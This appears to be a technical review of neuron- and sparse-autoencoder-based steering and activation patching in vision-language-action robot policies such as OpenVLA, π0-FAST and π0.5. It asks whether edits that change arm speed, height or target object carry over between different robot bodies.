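In simulation, Häon and colleagues amplified either "fast" or "slow" neurons in OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks. The hand moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" neurons amplified than with the "slow" ones. The effect ranged from almost none to large, depending on how many neurons they amplified and how strongly. When they amplified neurons associated with "up", those in the later half of the network changed the arm's movement much more than those in the earlier half.

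They then tested π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, on a real UR5 arm. π0-FAST couldn't do the tasks on this robot without further training, so they fine-tuned a separate model for each of two tasks. The demonstrations for the height test included low, medium and high movements, and those for the speed test included slow, medium and fast ones. Within each test, all the demonstrations had the same instruction.

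Amplifying six "low" neurons gave the lowest paths, and amplifying six neurons for "slow" or "safe" gave the smallest predicted movements. Amplifying the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference compared with the unmodified policy. Amplifying random neurons also had little effect, so the reductions in height and speed probably depended on which neurons the researchers chose.

In the speed test, however, Häon and colleagues ran all versions of the policy on the same observations but executed only the unmodified version's actions. The test shows that the edit made the predicted movements smaller, but it doesn't show whether the robot could finish the task at a slower speed.

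The two experiments suggest that the method can work on more than one arm. But OpenVLA and π0-FAST have different neurons, so a neuron for slowness in one has no direct counterpart in the other. The UR5 fine-tuning data also varied by design in height and speed, the properties the researchers wanted to control. Amplifying the "low" neurons may have less effect on a robot whose demonstrations all move at the same height.

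Even in one model, a neuron could have the same meaning for two robots but move them differently. For example, one of the "slow" neurons in π0-FAST also makes several action tokens more likely. Those tokens would produce a different movement on a robot that uses different commands or a different scale. Häon and colleagues also report that the meaning of these vectors can shift between models, tasks and points in time.

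### Colour neurons on Mobile ALOHA

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on one arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot. They had fine-tuned π0.5 to approach either red or yellow chips. To test steering, they gave it the instruction "Approach the chips." and amplified six neurons associated with either red or yellow, at the same strength Häon and colleagues had used on the UR5.

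Intervening on the neurons did not reliably steer the arm to the right colour. Over 10 trials per condition, the results varied widely and overlapped with those for random neurons. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

This isn't a clean failure to replicate the earlier result, because several things changed at once:

| | Häon and colleagues' physical test | Jin and colleagues' test |
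|---|---|---|
| Property | Speed or height | Colour of the target |
| Model | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
| What outputs the actions | The edited language model | A separate action expert |
| Robot | UR5 | One Mobile ALOHA arm |

Colour is probably harder to steer in this way than speed. A slower movement can follow the same path with smaller steps, but to approach the red chips, the policy has to combine "red" with their position in the image. Amplifying neurons for "red" doesn't by itself provide that position.

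π0.5's separate action expert may matter too. The edited neurons in π0-FAST can directly raise the probability of certain action tokens, whereas those in π0.5 can affect the movement only through the activations that the expert takes as input. In simulation, Jin and colleagues found that switching off single SAE features in π0.5's vision-language model barely changed its success rate, which stayed between 94.0% and 96.7%. Switching off highly ranked features in the action expert reduced the success rate to between 0% and 15.2%.

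Edits to π0.5's vision-language model can still redirect the robot, as the restored instructions showed. Grant and colleagues computed those edits from the model's responses to the instruction, whereas the colour neurons came from a comparison with the vocabulary. The colour test may have failed because of how the researchers chose the direction, rather than because π0.5 lacks a usable feature for colour.

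To find out whether the robot caused the result, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. They could start by testing π0-FAST's speed neurons on the ALOHA arm and its colour neurons on the UR5. If intervening on the speed neurons failed on ALOHA with the same weights, that would be better evidence against transfer between bodies.

Jin and colleagues also controlled height in π0.5, using SAE features in its action expert. Amplifying one feature 1.5 times made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher in one LIBERO task, and amplifying another made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher in a second task. The robot succeeded in every trial. But they chose these two features after testing several and didn't test them on another arm. For the ALOHA experiments, they trained new SAEs on a newly fine-tuned policy.

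### What changed along with the robot

None of these comparisons is known to have kept the weights fixed while changing the body:

| Comparison | Weights | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on LIBERO and a UR10e, by Grant and colleagues | Fine-tuned separately | Newly recorded on the UR10e |
| X-VLA on LIBERO and a WidowX, by the same group | Not reported | Injection between tasks in each setting |
| OpenVLA on LIBERO and π0-FAST on a UR5, by Häon and colleagues | Different models | Newly selected neurons |
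| π0.5 on LIBERO and an ALOHA arm, by Jin and colleagues | Fine-tuned separately | Newly trained SAEs |

A company could reasonably use these results to choose a method for studying a new robot. But it couldn't assume that an edit found on one robot would have the same effect on another, even if both run the same policy.

### Where the action expert reads the goal and the location

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (October 2026), a patching study, shows more precisely where such edits might be worth testing. It examined π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot using pairs of inputs that differed in the target object or in where the objects were. For example, one input might ask for an apple on the left and the other for a banana on the right.

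The researchers replaced what the action expert read from selected layers of the vision-language model, then measured how far the predicted path of the hand shifted. If τ₀ is the original path, τ₁ the path after patching and τ₂ the path for the other requested object, the shift is

E = (τ₁ − τ₀)·(τ₂ − τ₀) / ‖τ₂ − τ₀‖²

If the other object requires a path 20 cm farther to the right and patching moves the path 10 cm to the right, E is 0.5. All compared runs used the same random noise.

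The expert still computes the movement after this patch, whereas overwriting its last layer would fix the outcome in advance. The size of the shift therefore shows where information that affects the movement reaches the expert.

In MolmoBot, patching layer 24 alone gave an E of more than 0.5, and patching three layers around it gave nearly 0.7. In π0.5, the best single layer gave over 0.35 and the best group of three gave over 0.7. In MolmoAct2, the best single layer gave nearly 0.3 and the best group of three gave over 0.4. Patching most other layers had little effect.

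Retraining confirmed that the choice of layer matters. When MolmoBot was adapted so that its action expert could read only one layer, average success was 44.5% with layer 24 and 17.8% with layer 12. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials when its expert could read only layers 14 to 16 and in 64 of 100 when it could read all layers.

In the early and middle layers, the token for the object's name determines which object the robot selects. In the middle and late layers, other tokens carry information about the object's location.

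In π0.5, Grant and colleagues could restore the goal by editing layers 2 and 5 of the vision-language model, but not by editing layers 9 and 13 in a pilot experiment. Information from the instruction may already have spread beyond the edited tokens by those later layers. Jin and colleagues, also in π0.5, switched off 16 random sparse autoencoder features at once and found large effects at layer 0 but practically none at layer 16. An edit to the output of layer 16 comes too late to change what the action expert reads from layers 14 to 16.

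Some stages are therefore better candidates for sharing between robots than others:

| Stage | What two robots might share | What could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Object's name, early to middle layers | A direction that selects the apple or the banana | Fine-tuning could change the direction |
| Location, middle to late layers | The object's position in the image | Camera position, or coordinates tied to one robot's base |
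| Action expert | General properties such as slow or high | Reach, joints, speed and command format |
| Last layer before the output | Movements in a common command format | The meaning and scale of each command |

An intervention that changes which object the policy selects seems the most likely to work on another robot, because "pick up the apple" refers to the same object whichever arm is present. An intervention that changes a location is less likely to work without adjustment. Even if both robots have the same camera view, the policy may already have converted the image position into a movement that suits only one of them.

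There is also some evidence that fine-tuning changes early layers less than late ones. Grant and colleagues gave the same images to OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT and compared their average activations. The cosine similarity was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 but between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST before and after fine-tuning on data from Franka arms. The neurons' associations with action tokens changed far more than their associations with ordinary words.

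Both comparisons could miss changes that matter for an edit. A large component common to all activations can keep the cosine between averages close to 1 even if a small feature has changed direction, and a neuron can stay associated with the same words even if later layers use its output differently. The OpenVLA comparison also used only LIBERO's simulated Franka. To test whether selecting an object works the same way on two robots, researchers would need to make the same edit at the object's name on both, without fine-tuning the policy in between.
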